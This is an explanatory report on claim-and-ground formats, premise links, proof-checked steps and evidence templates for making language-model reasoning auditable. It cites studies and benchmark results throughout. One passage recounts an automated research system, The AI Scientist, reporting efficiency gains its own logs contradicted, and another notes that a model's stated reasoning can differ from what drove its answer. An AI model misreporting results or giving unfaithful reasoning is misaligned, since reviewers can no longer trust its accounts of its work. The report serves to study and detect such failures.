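# Claim-and-ground formats for making language-model reasoning auditable

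## What a claim-and-ground format asks of a model

A claim-and-ground format is a required layout for the reasoning a large language model writes as it works toward an answer. The model must break that reasoning into claims, each of which someone can judge true or false by itself, and give each claim a ground, which is the specific fact, quotation, record or earlier step that supports it. The aim is to let someone other than the model check the reasoning piece by piece. When several models work on a problem together, the format may also require each model to mark whether it agrees or disagrees with a particular claim made by another. Researchers have tried such layouts on radiology reports, financial questions and reviews of scientific literature.

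### Why errors hide in free-form reasoning

The usual alternative is free-form reasoning, also called chain of thought, which is step-by-step prose with no required layout. Asking for it improves performance on many tasks, and newer reasoning models produce it unasked, sometimes in more than a hundred steps. Anyone can read it, but finding its mistakes is harder. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a piece of flawed reasoning and asked them to find the wrong steps and their causes. Participants complained of length and repetition. Four could not trace premises to conclusions where the model had corrected itself, branched off or gone back on an earlier step. The survey identifies kinds of difficulty, but nine people are too few to show much about how common each one is.

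An error often shows up at a later step than the one where it entered, so patience alone is not enough to find its source. Suppose a model makes a false assumption in step three. The assumption may look reasonable beside the first two steps, steps four to six may follow from it, and the contradiction may surface only in step seven. A checker that compares each step only with the question and the steps already accepted will tend to flag step seven. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, prove that making such a checker more skilled would not fix this, because two pieces of reasoning can look identical to it at every step and still differ in where the fault first becomes detectable.

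Models have trouble finding errors in their reasoning partly because the steps aren't clearly separated. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models write their reasoning in steps that each did exactly one thing. They then asked the same models to find the first error in the wrong solutions, once with the steps numbered and once with the same text joined into continuous prose. The models located errors more reliably in the numbered version, and after backtracking to the error they corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the models only had to return a number for the numbered steps but had to quote the faulty passage from the joined text. The models also didn't have to give grounds, so the result supports separating claims but doesn't show what naming grounds adds.

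### What "auditable" means

In this report, reasoning is auditable when a third party can pick any claim in it, find the stated support and test whether that support holds. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also requires that independent reviewers be able to verify claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the output, the record of links between claims and evidence, and the cited sources. A system fails this requirement if reviewers have to rerun the experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs.

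The main example is a report by The AI Scientist, an automated research system. The report claimed to have made a neural network's training more efficient, although the experiment had used 23% more computing operations and 18% more time. The improvement was in accuracy. The logs contained all of this, but outside evaluators still spent hours working through code and logs to find the error, because a log of actions does not record which result is meant to support which claim. If the report had put "training became more efficient" next to the accuracy figure it was based on, a reader would probably have noticed the mismatch immediately.

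Rasheed and colleagues measure two properties that people easily confuse. Coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source. Soundness is the share of cited claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim. A pair counts as supported if its score for logical support passes a set threshold. A report can have full coverage and look scholarly even though its soundness is poor. Auditable reasoning can also be wrong, but a stranger can find this out with little effort.

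### Claim, ground and warrant

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Someone challenging an assertion may ask "What have you got to go on?", and the answer is a ground (Toulmin first called it "data"). Or the challenger may accept the ground and ask "How do you get there?" That question calls for a warrant rather than more facts. A warrant is a general rule that licenses the step from grounds of this kind to claims of this kind. In Toulmin's stock example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the ground is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects.

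The full model has three more parts. Backing supports the warrant itself, and here it is the British Nationality Acts. A qualifier, such as "presumably", shows how strongly the ground supports the claim. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant would not apply, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners.

Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, argues that a warrant is a rule of inference, not an unstated premise, and that a given step rarely has just one. Take the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The rule behind it might concern marijuana alone, or anything no more dangerous than alcohol, or anything no more dangerous than some other legal thing. Hitchcock considers it a mistake to search for the one rule the speaker "really" assumed, and more useful to ask whether any established rule licenses the step.

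Claim-and-ground formats usually leave out the warrant, the rule that connects a cited passage to the claim. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) use a typical bare version for auditing in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. Each step consists of a single claim, the labelled passages it cites and optionally a confidence figure, and a separate verifier judges the step. People ordinarily leave warrants out too. Toulmin observed that they appeal to data explicitly and to warrants implicitly. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, tried Toulmin's model on 40 persuasive comments and forum posts, found that writers almost never state a warrant, and dropped the category from their scheme.

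Leaving out the warrant, the rule that links the ground to the claim, need not be a problem. Hitchcock drew 50 arguments at random from scholarly books and could easily supply a warrant for 49 of them, so writers may omit the rule because readers can fill it in. But readers may also fill in a rule without noticing, and so fail to dispute it when they should.

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which people and a language model edit Toulmin-style arguments together. In one example, a researcher tests the claim that a redesigned cancer immunotherapy improves outcomes for patients. Sixteen pieces of evidence support the claim and four oppose it, but twelve of the sixteen come from studies in mice. Those twelve support the claim only if the results in mice carry over to patients, and none of the six papers in the collection states that assumption. The one late-stage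 clinical trial among the papers found a response rate of 27.7% with the new drug added, against 36.0% without it. A list of only claims and grounds would show sixteen properly filled entries and omit the assumption linking mice to patients. GroundWork has a place for warrants, so it shows this assumption, marked as inferred, and the researcher can dispute it.

A few other formats require an explicit warrant. *Odyssey* (Mahadevan, 2026) describes an "argument ticket" with fields for all six of Toulmin's parts of an argument.

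### The update and the slow clock

A small invented case shows what such a record can and cannot reveal. A server has started to produce errors, and two agents, each a language model, have to say why. They have two facts to work with:

- F1: a software update finished at 14:02.
- F2: the server logged its first error at 13:57.

Agent A claims that the update caused the errors and cites F1 as its ground. Agent B marks its disagreement and cites F2: the errors began before the update finished, so the update did not cause them. Both entries are well formed, and B's argument looks better. Then a technician finds that the clock behind F2 runs ten minutes slow. The first error came at 14:07, five minutes after the update, so B's well-formed objection rested on a false ground.

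The correction does not prove A right. F1 gives only the time of an update, and the unstated warrant, that a change shortly before a fault may be taken as its cause, is weak. B's warrant, that an effect cannot precede its cause, is much better, but it could also be rebutted because an update can break things before it finishes. B also needed F1 to compare the times but did not name it.

Four separate questions apply to either ground.

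| Question | A's ground, F1 | B's ground, F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Yes, the update record has the entry. | Yes, the log has a line stamped 13:57. |
| Does it support the claim? | Weakly. | Yes, together with F1 and if the time is right. |
| Is it true? | Nobody has found a fault in it. | No, the real time was 14:07. |
| Did the model use it? | The record cannot show this. | The record cannot show this. |

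Working systems address different subsets of these questions, so it helps to check which ones a system covers before trusting its use of the word "grounded". *ChestPheNoT* (2026), which extracts findings from radiology reports and cites a passage for each, tests existence and support. A finding gets credit only if its status is correct, a program can locate the passage in the report, and a judge accepts that the passage supports the finding.

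The judge's decisions depended on an unstated warrant, the rule that connects a cited passage to a label. For findings labelled "uncertain", the model tended to cite words such as "stable" or "unchanged", and the judge accepted only 42% of the passages cited for that label. The convention behind the reference labels permits the step from "stable" to "uncertain", but the judge was instructed not to accept it.

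Support and truth can differ just as easily. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) counts a statement as grounded if the model's own earlier reasoning supports it, without checking outside evidence. By that standard, B's conclusion is grounded whether or not the clock was right. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do financial research, audits every claim twice. The first verdict is whether the agent's own records support the claim, and the second is whether the claim is factually verified, unverified or refuted. "The first error came at 13:57" would count as grounded, and also as refuted after the technician's visit. Before the visit, a careful auditor with no second clock to consult should have called it unverified, which an audit limited to "true" and "false" would not have allowed.

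Use differs from the others because it concerns the model rather than the evidence. B may have read the log, compared the times and drawn its conclusion from them, or it may have concluded "not the update" for some other reason and picked F2 afterwards because it fitted. The entry would look the same in both cases, and there is good evidence that a model's stated reasoning can differ from what drove its answer.

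A claim-and-ground layout can by itself enforce only that the model names a ground, by rejecting any entry that leaves the field empty. Detecting that a ground such as "F9" refers to nothing also requires a list of facts and a program that looks entries up in it. A lookup is not enough to check whether the ground supports the claim, whether it is true, or whether the model used it.

### Wrappers and demanded content

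Even that modest guarantee holds only if the layout has a place for grounds, and many required layouts have none. JSON, which stores text in labelled fields, and XML, which uses paired tags, organize text but don't by themselves require grounds for claims. Agent A could return a valid JSON object with one field for the answer and another for the explanation, and fill the explanation with three paragraphs of free-form prose. Software would read it without error, but a human auditor would be no better off than without the JSON. A plain numbered list, however, can require a ground for every claim.

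In Mahadevan's Odyssey, the agents exchange JSON files. One file holds an ordered list of steps to carry out, and another is the argument ticket, which holds claims, grounds and warrants. Only the ticket requires the agent writing it to support what it says. So when a developer says a model gives "structured output", that doesn't tell us whether anyone can audit the output. Requiring a layout can also reduce a model's accuracy somewhat, so it matters which kind the developer requires.

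### Records made during and after the reasoning

Agent B may write its claim and ground while it is still working on the problem, or another program may construct the record from B's finished answer. *EvidenceLens* (2026) constructs the record from finished financial answers. It compares an answer's claims with the available text, tables and charts, and scores each pairing on measures such as similarity of meaning and agreement of numbers. Chen and colleagues also start from finished reasoning. Their tool splits it into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. They report that this method recovers 90% of the premises.

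Adding the links afterwards works for any answer, puts no constraint on the model while it reasons, and lets someone other than the original writer choose the evidence. But the links are then the auditor's reconstruction, and at 90% recall about one premise in ten is missing. Rasheed and colleagues argue that checking after the fact cannot recover reasoning that nobody wrote down and comes too late to stop errors from building up. They do not measure either effect, though the second claim, at least, is hard to dispute. If B names F2 while the two agents are still working, someone can check the clock before either agent builds on F2.

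What a link means also depends on when it is added. When B writes "F2" beside its claim, it cites F2 as the ground for that claim, whether or not it actually relied on F2. If a matching program instead attaches F2 after B has finished its answer, the link shows only that the log contains something that fits, and B may never have opened the log.

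## Linking each step to its premises and checking it against them

The ground for a reasoning step is often another step. For example, line seven of a calculation may need only line six and a number from the question. A premise link points from a step to the earlier steps or given facts it depends on. A checker can then judge whether the step follows from those premises without reading the rest of the solution.

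GPT-3.5 checked reasoning more accurately when it saw only the premises each step cited. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave the model complete solutions to judge, half of them sound and half flawed. It recognized 97% of the sound solutions but only 7% of the flawed ones, for an overall accuracy of 52%. Accuracy rose to 69% when the model checked one step at a time against only the premises that step cited. It was only 57% when the model checked single steps with all the earlier text in view, so going step by step explains only part of the gain. The gain also depended on including a worked example of a check in the prompt, since accuracy was 53% without one.

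The method helps little when every step depends on all the steps before it. On a task that requires joining the last letters of a list of words, accuracy stayed at 51%.

### What counts as a premise

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the idea precisely. They call a solution with such links a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. For a step sᵢ, the premise set Pᵢ is a subset of the earlier steps that meets two conditions:

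- Verifiability: F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1
- Minimality: F(sᵢ | Pᵢ ∖ {sⱼ}) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ

F equals 1 if a checker given only those premises could determine whether the step is correct, and 0 otherwise. The premises must be enough to check the step, and removing any one of them must make the check impossible. A wrong step can meet both conditions, because F depends only on whether the step can be checked. The definition doesn't include a way to compute F, and the experiments use a language model's judgement instead.

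The algorithm has three stages:

1. For each step, a model reads everything before it and lists the step's premises.
2. A model looks for a mathematical error in the step by itself, and then for a logical inconsistency between the step and its premises. An error that turns up here is a native error, because it arises in the step.
3. A program follows the links. If a step passed stage two but at least one of its premises is wrong, the program marks the step as an inherited error, which Mukherjee and colleagues call an accumulation error.

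### An example with pens

Suppose a question supplies four facts and a model writes four steps.

| No. | Content | Links | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 3 boxes with 12 pens in each. | given | |
| 2 | The teacher gives away 5 pens. | given | |
| 3 | 4 children share the remaining pens equally. | given | |
| 4 | Each box costs 2 pounds. | given | |
| 5 | 3 boxes of 12 pens make 36 pens. | 1 | correct |
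| 6 | 36 minus 5 leaves 32 pens. | 2, 5 | native error |
| 7 | 32 pens shared by 4 children is 8 each. | 3, 6 | inherited error |
| 8 | 3 boxes at 2 pounds cost 6 pounds. | 1, 4 | correct |

Checking step 6 requires two premises, that there were 36 pens and that the teacher gave away 5. Together they show that the answer should be 31. If either were missing, the checker could not determine whether the step used the right numbers. Adding the price of a box would not harm the check, but the set of premises would no longer be minimal.

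The arithmetic in step 7 is correct, since 32 divided by 4 is 8, but the step relies on step 6, which contains the error. The program finds this by following the link from step 7 back to step 6. No links lead from step 8 back to step 6, so the error cannot have affected step 8.

An auditor can therefore keep steps 5 and 8, correct step 6, and redo step 7, which now gives each child 7 pens with 3 left over. Without links, a cautious auditor would discard everything after the first mistake, including the correct price. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, earlier work took this approach. Links save little work here, but they could save a lot in a solution of a hundred steps with several branches.

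Researchers differ in how they treat a step like number 7. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) presents a method that tests each claim using only earlier claims that have already passed. Step 6 would fail and be dropped, leaving the figure 32 in step 7 without support, so step 7 would fail too. The same steps survive as under PARC, but the auditor can no longer distinguish incorrect arithmetic from correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

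*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step as correct if it merely restates an earlier mistake, but as wrong if it uses the mistake to reach a conclusion. The wrong step takes the label of the original mistake. For example, if a model reports a dog's bark that isn't in the recording and later picks an answer because of it, both steps are labeled as errors about what is in the recording. Under PARC's definition, even the restatement would be an inherited error, so error counts from the two can't be compared directly.

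### Who writes the links

In the 2023 experiments, the reasoning model wrote the links itself, in a format Ling and colleagues call Natural Program. The model first lists and numbers the facts in the question. It then starts each step with the step's number and the numbers of the premises it uses, so step 6 above would begin "#6 (by #2 #5)". Templates for agents that gather evidence similarly require links, but to files or search results instead of earlier steps.

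PARC lets the reasoner write as it normally would and has a model add the links afterwards. Unlike Natural Program, it therefore doesn't depend on the reasoner following a format, but its links are reconstructions. A reasoner that declares its own links, however, may cite carelessly, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did.

The way a model is asked for the links also affects their accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues asked about every pair of steps separately ("is this one a premise of that one?") instead of asking for all of a step's premises at once. On correct solutions to school maths problems, this raised the share of premises GPT-4o found from 94% to 99%, but lowered the share of its links that were right from 89% to 75%. It included more indirect dependencies, as if step 7 in the example cited fact 1 because the pens originally came in boxes. The number of questions also grows with the square of the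 number of steps.

### How much the links help to find errors

Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset, PERL (Premises and ERrors identification in Language models), to test PARC. It draws on four collections of maths problems, from school exercises to competition questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote the solutions. The researchers sampled 50 solutions with the right final answer and 50 with a wrong one. They also had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions and carry the consequences through the later steps.

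The reference labels also came from a model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked about a tenth of them by hand and found few discrepancies: of 71 samples, 4 had one in the premises and 5 in the error labels. Still, the scores below measure agreement with o1-preview, which was sometimes wrong.

Recall and precision measure how well a model links a step to its premises. Recall is the share of the true premises that the model finds, and precision is the share of its proposed premises that are right. Across the four collections, Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of 96% to 98% and a precision of 70% to 81%. GPT-4o's recall was 90% to 94%, and the smallest Qwen model's was 60% to 73%. Mukherjee and colleagues put recall first because a step can still be checked when it has a superfluous premise, but may not be checkable when one is missing. However, at 70% precision roughly three in ten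 links are superfluous, and the method is supposed to keep superfluous text out.

The headline result is that checking steps against their linked premises, instead of everything written so far, improves the classification of steps as correct, wrong or inherited by 6 to 16 percentage points. The full results vary more, with Qwen 2.5 72B gaining 17 points on one collection and Llama 3.1 8B losing 5 on another. For these figures, each model first predicted the links and then used them. Three models were also tested with the reference links. Their scores differed by at most 3.5 points from those with predicted links, which did slightly better in a few cases.

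Most of the improvement on flawed solutions came from inherited errors. In wrong solutions to the school problems, Llama 3.1 70B identified 12% of inherited errors with the full context and 58% with predicted links. GPT-4o's rate rose from 13% to 45%. But the amount of context wasn't the only difference between the two conditions. With full context, the model had to choose among four labels in a single query, while PARC used separate queries for different kinds of error and a program to identify inherited ones. Some of the gain probably comes from these procedural differences. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to find errors, but the comparison can't show how much the shorter context contributed.

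The links also made checkers more likely to fault correct steps. This effect was often small for the larger models, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on entirely correct solutions to the competition problems fell from 91% to 51%, so it was wrongly faulting about half of the steps. Every model found planted errors more easily than natural ones, which is a reason to give less weight to tests that use only planted errors.

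### Later tests with newer models

The PARC experiments used only models from 2024, and the closest later tests each differ from PARC in more than the models. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) tested how well nine models link reasoning steps, using 2,417 questions that take several look-ups to answer. When the models received the individual steps with their answers and only had to connect them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the whole set of links exactly for 98.6% of the questions, GPT-5 for 96.7%, and Llama 3.1 70B, one of the better linkers in PARC, for 77.8%.

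The models did less well when they had to break the question into steps themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 89% of the reference links, GPT-5 81% and Llama 3.1 70B 61%. More steps made the task harder, especially for Llama, which fell from 78% on two-step questions to 34% on four-step questions, while Claude fell from 92% to 81%. Some of the missed links may not be errors, since a question can have more than one valid breakdown. On this evidence, linking the steps of a finished solution is a nearly solved problem for good models from 2025, at least when the steps are few and clearly separated.

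A model can link its steps well and still get the steps wrong. When the models received the sub-questions and had to supply answers and links, GPT-5's links were almost perfect, but its intermediate answers matched the reference wording less well than those of Llama 3.1 70B.

The closest thing to a replication on error-finding is a tool by Chen and colleagues that uses PARC's method to link the sentences of finished reasoning. The 90% recall they quote is PARC's figure. They tested the tool with GPT-5 on 13 long pieces of reasoning containing 1,171 checkable sentences. The tool found 80% of the errors, compared with 66% when GPT-5 simply judged each sentence. But only 31% of the sentences the tool flagged were wrong, compared with 43% for the simpler method.

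We can learn little about the links themselves from this, because the tool also searches the web for facts and passes each inference to a logic solver. The solver flags even small leaps and unstated assumptions, and the tool marks a claim as a factual error if its sources are missing or conflict. Chen and colleagues chose this strictness because they consider a false alarm less harmful to a reader than a missed error. About seven in ten flags are false alarms, so a reader still has to check many sentences that have no error.

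### What a missing or wrong link does

A missing link can make the check reject a valid inference or miss an inherited error. Suppose step 7 in the pen example cites only fact 3, that four children share the remaining pens. A strict checker will reject the step because fact 3 doesn't include the number 32. A lenient checker will approve it because 32 divided by 4 is 8. The program then looks for a faulty premise, finds no link to step 6, and marks step 7 as correct, so the error inherited from step 6 goes undetected.

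Ling and colleagues report a case in which the checker rejected a step with a correct answer. In the problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April, and the question was how much it rained in April. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated 0.46 inches but cited only the April fact, so the checker rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count this as a success because the reasoning cited the wrong premises, but discarding the solution would also discard a correct answer. Overall, discarding solutions that failed the check slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers.

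A shortcut is harder to notice. Suppose step 7 cites the original 36 pens and the 5 the teacher gave away, and skips step 6. The checker will calculate that 31 pens were left and label step 7 a native error. If an auditor then corrects step 6, the links won't show that step 7 depends on it. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, shortcuts were the most common linking fault for seven of the nine models. They affected only 1.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's link sets, but 19% of Llama 3.1 70B's. The two smallest models more often left out the link into the final answer, partly because they copied the pattern of an example in the prompt.

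Liu and colleagues also measured how such faults affect later work. They took 446 questions for which Llama 3.1 70B's links were well formed but inexact. Every link pointed to a real step, there were no loops, and every step led to the answer, so a program that checks only the form of the links would have passed all 446. A method that calculated its answer by following the links scored 0.599 with these and 0.657 with the reference links, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the links were only part of the prompt, the scores were nearly the same (0.620 against 0.622).

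Even perfect links may not immediately show where an error began. A false assumption can seem reasonable given its premises and pass the check, then lead to a contradiction several steps later. Wang and colleagues distinguish the step that exposes an error from the step that introduced it. Links narrow the search, since the error should have begun in one of the steps that the exposing step depends on, but somebody still has to judge which one introduced it.

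### Statements that do not follow strictly

Outside mathematics, a step often makes a conclusion likely without proving it. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* adapts the method to such cases. A language model looks at small groups of earlier statements and judges whether each group proves a later statement, makes it plausible, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. A program then works backwards from every statement. A statement counts as supported only if at least one group supports it and every statement in that group can be traced back to the question. A statement with no usable support is called an orphan, and one supported only by statements that cannot be traced back is called unsupported.

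If the pen solution had included a statement that the children were all under ten, that statement would be an orphan. A conclusion that they needed thicker pens because of their age would be unsupported.

The main test used 40 real cases in children's urology, with 305 statements of model reasoning that physicians had labelled. Qwen3-30B accepted 96% of the good statements but caught only 4% of the problematic ones when asked directly whether each could be trusted. In the audit, where the same model supplied only the local judgements and the program did the rest, it accepted only 59% of the good statements but caught 51% of the problematic ones. On olympiad mathematics, the strongest of the four open models did better as a direct judge than in the audit. On the medical statements, GPT-5.4-mini as a direct judge came within 0.01 of the best audit on a score that combines accuracy on good and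 problematic statements.

In the medical reasoning, 38% to 46% of statements were orphans, but only 6% to 10% were unsupported. In mathematics the two were about equally common. This fits the habit of introducing a plausible clinical claim without tying it to the patient. In one case the model recommended reassurance and no further imaging, and a physician disagreed. The audit marked the recommendation as unsupported because it relied on two orphan claims about the patient's condition. Some orphans may still be true, however. A physician would supply the connecting medical knowledge without thinking, but an audit that looks only at the model's own statements lacks that knowledge. Such an audit will also pass whatever follows from a false early premise.

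Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) instead used software to test the claims rather than the links. They turned models' reasoning about 21 kinds of logic puzzle into claims and links, then used the puzzle software to establish with certainty whether a claim such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9" was true. A language model assigned the links, and the researchers inspected them by hand. Their method can find how many inferences deep the first false claim is. But a model can guess a true claim without deducing it, so testing the claims cannot replace testing the links.

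### Steps that a proof checker can test

Two systems from 2026 replace the language model's judgement of each step with a proof. Both go back to having the reasoner write its own links, and train it to do so. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) requires the reasoner to state, for every step, the dependencies, the conclusion in formal logic and the rule of inference that connects them. The rule is what Toulmin called a warrant. Most claim-and-ground formats leave warrants out, and this one allows only rules of logic.

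A solver then checks whether all the named dependencies can be true while the conclusion is false. If they can't, the conclusion follows. For example, someone might reason that managers have access, Alex is not a manager, and so Alex has no access. This step fails because the solver finds a consistent situation in which both premises hold and Alex does have access, perhaps as an engineer. A separate check tests whether the step applied the rule it named.

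The program adds each step that passes to a list of trusted conclusions, and later steps may cite only the original premises and that list. This is stricter than PARC because a faulty step never becomes available to build on, so an inherited error cannot pass as locally valid. Once the reasoning is complete, the program traces back from the answer to find which steps it depends on, and an auditor can ignore the others, even if they are correct.

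A format this strict does not make a model reason well. After training, Qwen3-8B answered 93% of a set of hard logic problems correctly, and 90% of its steps passed both the solver and the rule check. With the same training, the older Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% correctly. The solver accepted 59% of its steps, but only 19% passed both checks.

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, use almost the same record for each step, and give the model full reward in training only if the answer is right and every step passes its check. Compared with rewarding right answers alone, this made little difference to accuracy on hard problems, at 93% and 91%. But the share of solutions with both a right answer and sound reasoning was 76% with the step checks and 22% without them. A language model judged the soundness,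 so these figures are approximate, but a lenient judge is unlikely to explain a gap of 54 points. The gap also shows that a right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

### What a passed check guarantees

When every step passes a proof check, the conclusion is true as long as the premises are true and the formal statements mean what the original words meant. Either condition can fail without any sign in the record.

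Translation is the less obvious problem. In the system by Zhang and colleagues, the problems come with premises already written in formal logic, so the experiments don't test whether a model can translate an ordinary question. Ling and colleagues show that a model can misread a question even when no formal logic is involved. In their example, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her parents give her more pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has now. GPT-3.5 took "pennies" as a unit of money, converted the quarters and started from 267. The later steps followed correctly from that number, and the checker did not catch the mistake. Chen, Zhou and Zhang point out that when a model writes both prose and formal steps, the formal steps may leave out part of the prose argument, so a reader of the prose may rely on something that no prover tested.

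One way to guard against false premises is to audit them before the reasoning starts. In *Audit-of-Understanding*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) have a model list the assumptions a question requires, mark each as supported or missing, and then answer using only the supported ones. They prove that if the audit is perfect, the answer never depends on an unsupported assumption. The answer can still be wrong if the model reasons badly from supported assumptions, which they count as a separate source of error.

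Real audits make mistakes, and the risk grows with the number of assumptions. If an auditor wrongly accepts 5% of unsupported assumptions and a model proposes ten of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%, assuming the mistakes are independent. The proof also relies on the model ignoring the assumptions that failed. The final prompt still contains them, labelled as missing, and tells the model to use only the others, but nothing forces it to comply. A supported assumption can also be false. The auditor may use only what the question states or clearly implies, so it would accept a false statement in the question, and catching that error requires outside evidence.

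## Templates that demand evidence before a conclusion

An agent that can search files can collect outside evidence for its premises, but it often guesses instead. For example, it may infer what a function does from its name. A template can discourage this by including a field for the file and line where the function is defined. The agent has to find the definition before it can fill in the field honestly.

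In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested such templates on agents that judge software by reading it. They call a completed template a certificate. It has the parts of a proof, but the agent writes it in ordinary language because translating a whole software project into formal logic is impractical.

The main task is to decide whether two patches, which are proposed changes to the same code, are equivalent, meaning that the same project tests pass and fail with either one. The agent may search and read the project's files for up to 100 steps and run small scripts it writes, but it can't run the project or its tests. The baseline is a free-form agent with the same tools that only has to explain its thinking and answer yes or no.

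### The certificate, field by field

One pair of patches comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Both try to fix Django's two-digit format for years before 1000, so that the year 476 appears as "76". Patch 1 pads the year to four digits with a function called `format` and keeps the last two. Patch 2 divides the year by 100 and keeps the remainder.

The free-form agent concluded that both patches turn 476 into "76" and called them equivalent. It had assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function, but the file that both patches change defines its own `format` at line 340, which Python uses instead. Django's version expects a date, so Patch 1 crashes when it passes a number.

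The agent with the template found this. Its findings fit the template's fields as follows:

| Field | What the agent must write | Django example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Nothing. The template supplies the meaning of "equivalent". | Same test results |
| Premises | What each patch changes and what the tests check | Two ways to shorten a year, and a test with a year before 1000 |
| Test claims | For each test and patch, "pass" or "fail", with a trace through the code as the reason | Patch 1 fails because Django's `format` can't handle the number 476. Patch 2 passes because the remainder is 76. |
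| Edge cases | What each patch does with unusual inputs that the tests use | The year 476 |
| Counterexample | A test with different results, or an argument that none exists | The test for years before 1000 |
| Conclusion | The definition applied to the results, then yes or no | Not equivalent |

The test claims are the grounds for the conclusion, and each claim needs a trace as its own ground. To write the trace for Patch 1, the agent searched for the definition of `format`, which exposed the false assumption. However, the published trace has sections on method definitions and framework behavior that the printed template for this task lacks, so the agent may have worked from a version that pointed it to the definition more directly.

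A second template, for finding the code responsible for a failed test, also sets rules for the search. Before opening a file, the agent must write what it expects to find and why. After reading the file, it must record what it saw, with line numbers, and say whether the expectation held. For each suspected location, the agent must cite a claim about the code, and for each claim, a premise about the test.

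In one case, a Java program crashed because a method kept calling itself. The free-form agent blamed that method, but the agent with the template traced the data back to the real cause, an earlier line that had overwritten a safe value.

Requiring more text doesn't always help. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models judge whether short programs met their specifications. In one collection of programs, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct ones when it gave only a verdict, and 73.2% when it also had to explain any "no" and correct the program. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate rose much less, from 25.6% to 34.1%. These prompts put the verdict first and required reasons only for a "no", whereas the Meta template requires an argument for either answer before the agent gives it. That difference may matter, but Jin and Chen didn't test prompts that put the reasons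 first.

### Accuracy with and without the template

Ugare and Chandra first tested the template on 170 pairs of patches that agents had written for real faults in open-source software. They chose difficult pairs, including patches that looked alike but gave different test results. With the template, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.8% and its average number of steps from 10.1 to 28.2.

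Their percentages correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. Errors fell from 22 to 7 on the equivalent pairs, but only from 15 to 12 on the others. So most of the gain came from fewer reports of differences that didn't affect the tests. The Django example, in which the template exposed a hidden difference, shows the less common kind of improvement.

The next test used 200 patches written by a single agent, half of them correct. The model had to decide whether each was equivalent to a known correct patch.

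| Method | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call with the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call with the patches and the files they change | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Free-form agent | 84.5% (20.7 steps) | 87.0% (19.7 steps) |
| Agent with the template | 91.5% (43.2 steps) | 93.0% (37.8 steps) |

Results on the other tasks were less consistent. On 15 questions about code, Opus's score rose from 78.3% to 87.0%, but Sonnet's rose only from 84.2% to 84.8%. Two models graded the answers against experts' marking schemes. In a test on 90 Java bugs, Opus found every faulty region within five guesses for 47.8% of the bugs, up from 43.3%, a difference of four bugs. Sonnet's share fell from 31.1% to 30.0%.

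### Layout or extra work

The template nearly tripled the number of steps on the difficult pairs and about doubled it on the 200 patches. The agent may therefore have done better simply because it worked longer. The researchers did not run the control needed to test this, in which a free-form agent would have to take as many steps and write as much text as the agent with the template.

Some of their other results suggest that taking more steps isn't enough to improve performance. On the 200 patches, the free-form Opus agent took about 20 steps and did no better than a single call that included the changed files. Sonnet took almost eight more steps per code question with the template but barely improved.

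The template also helped in a small test where Opus received all the relevant Java code at once and had to find the bugs in a single call. With the template, the share of bugs for which it found every faulty region within five guesses rose from 55.6% to 63.9%, a difference of about three bugs. Opus couldn't open more files in this test, so reading more code can't explain the gain, but writing more might.

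Other studies come closer to separating the two explanations, though none tests this template. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents stop improving, or get worse, when they continue past a certain budget, even when they summarize their progress or get feedback from a stronger model.

*Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) controls for length. Training a model on reasoning with a summary block after each part improved its results by 3.66% on average. Filling the same blocks with meaningless tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved them by 1.69%, so nearly half of the gain appeared without the summaries' content. But this experiment concerns summaries in training data, and an agent that takes more steps also sees more evidence, which meaningless tokens can't provide.

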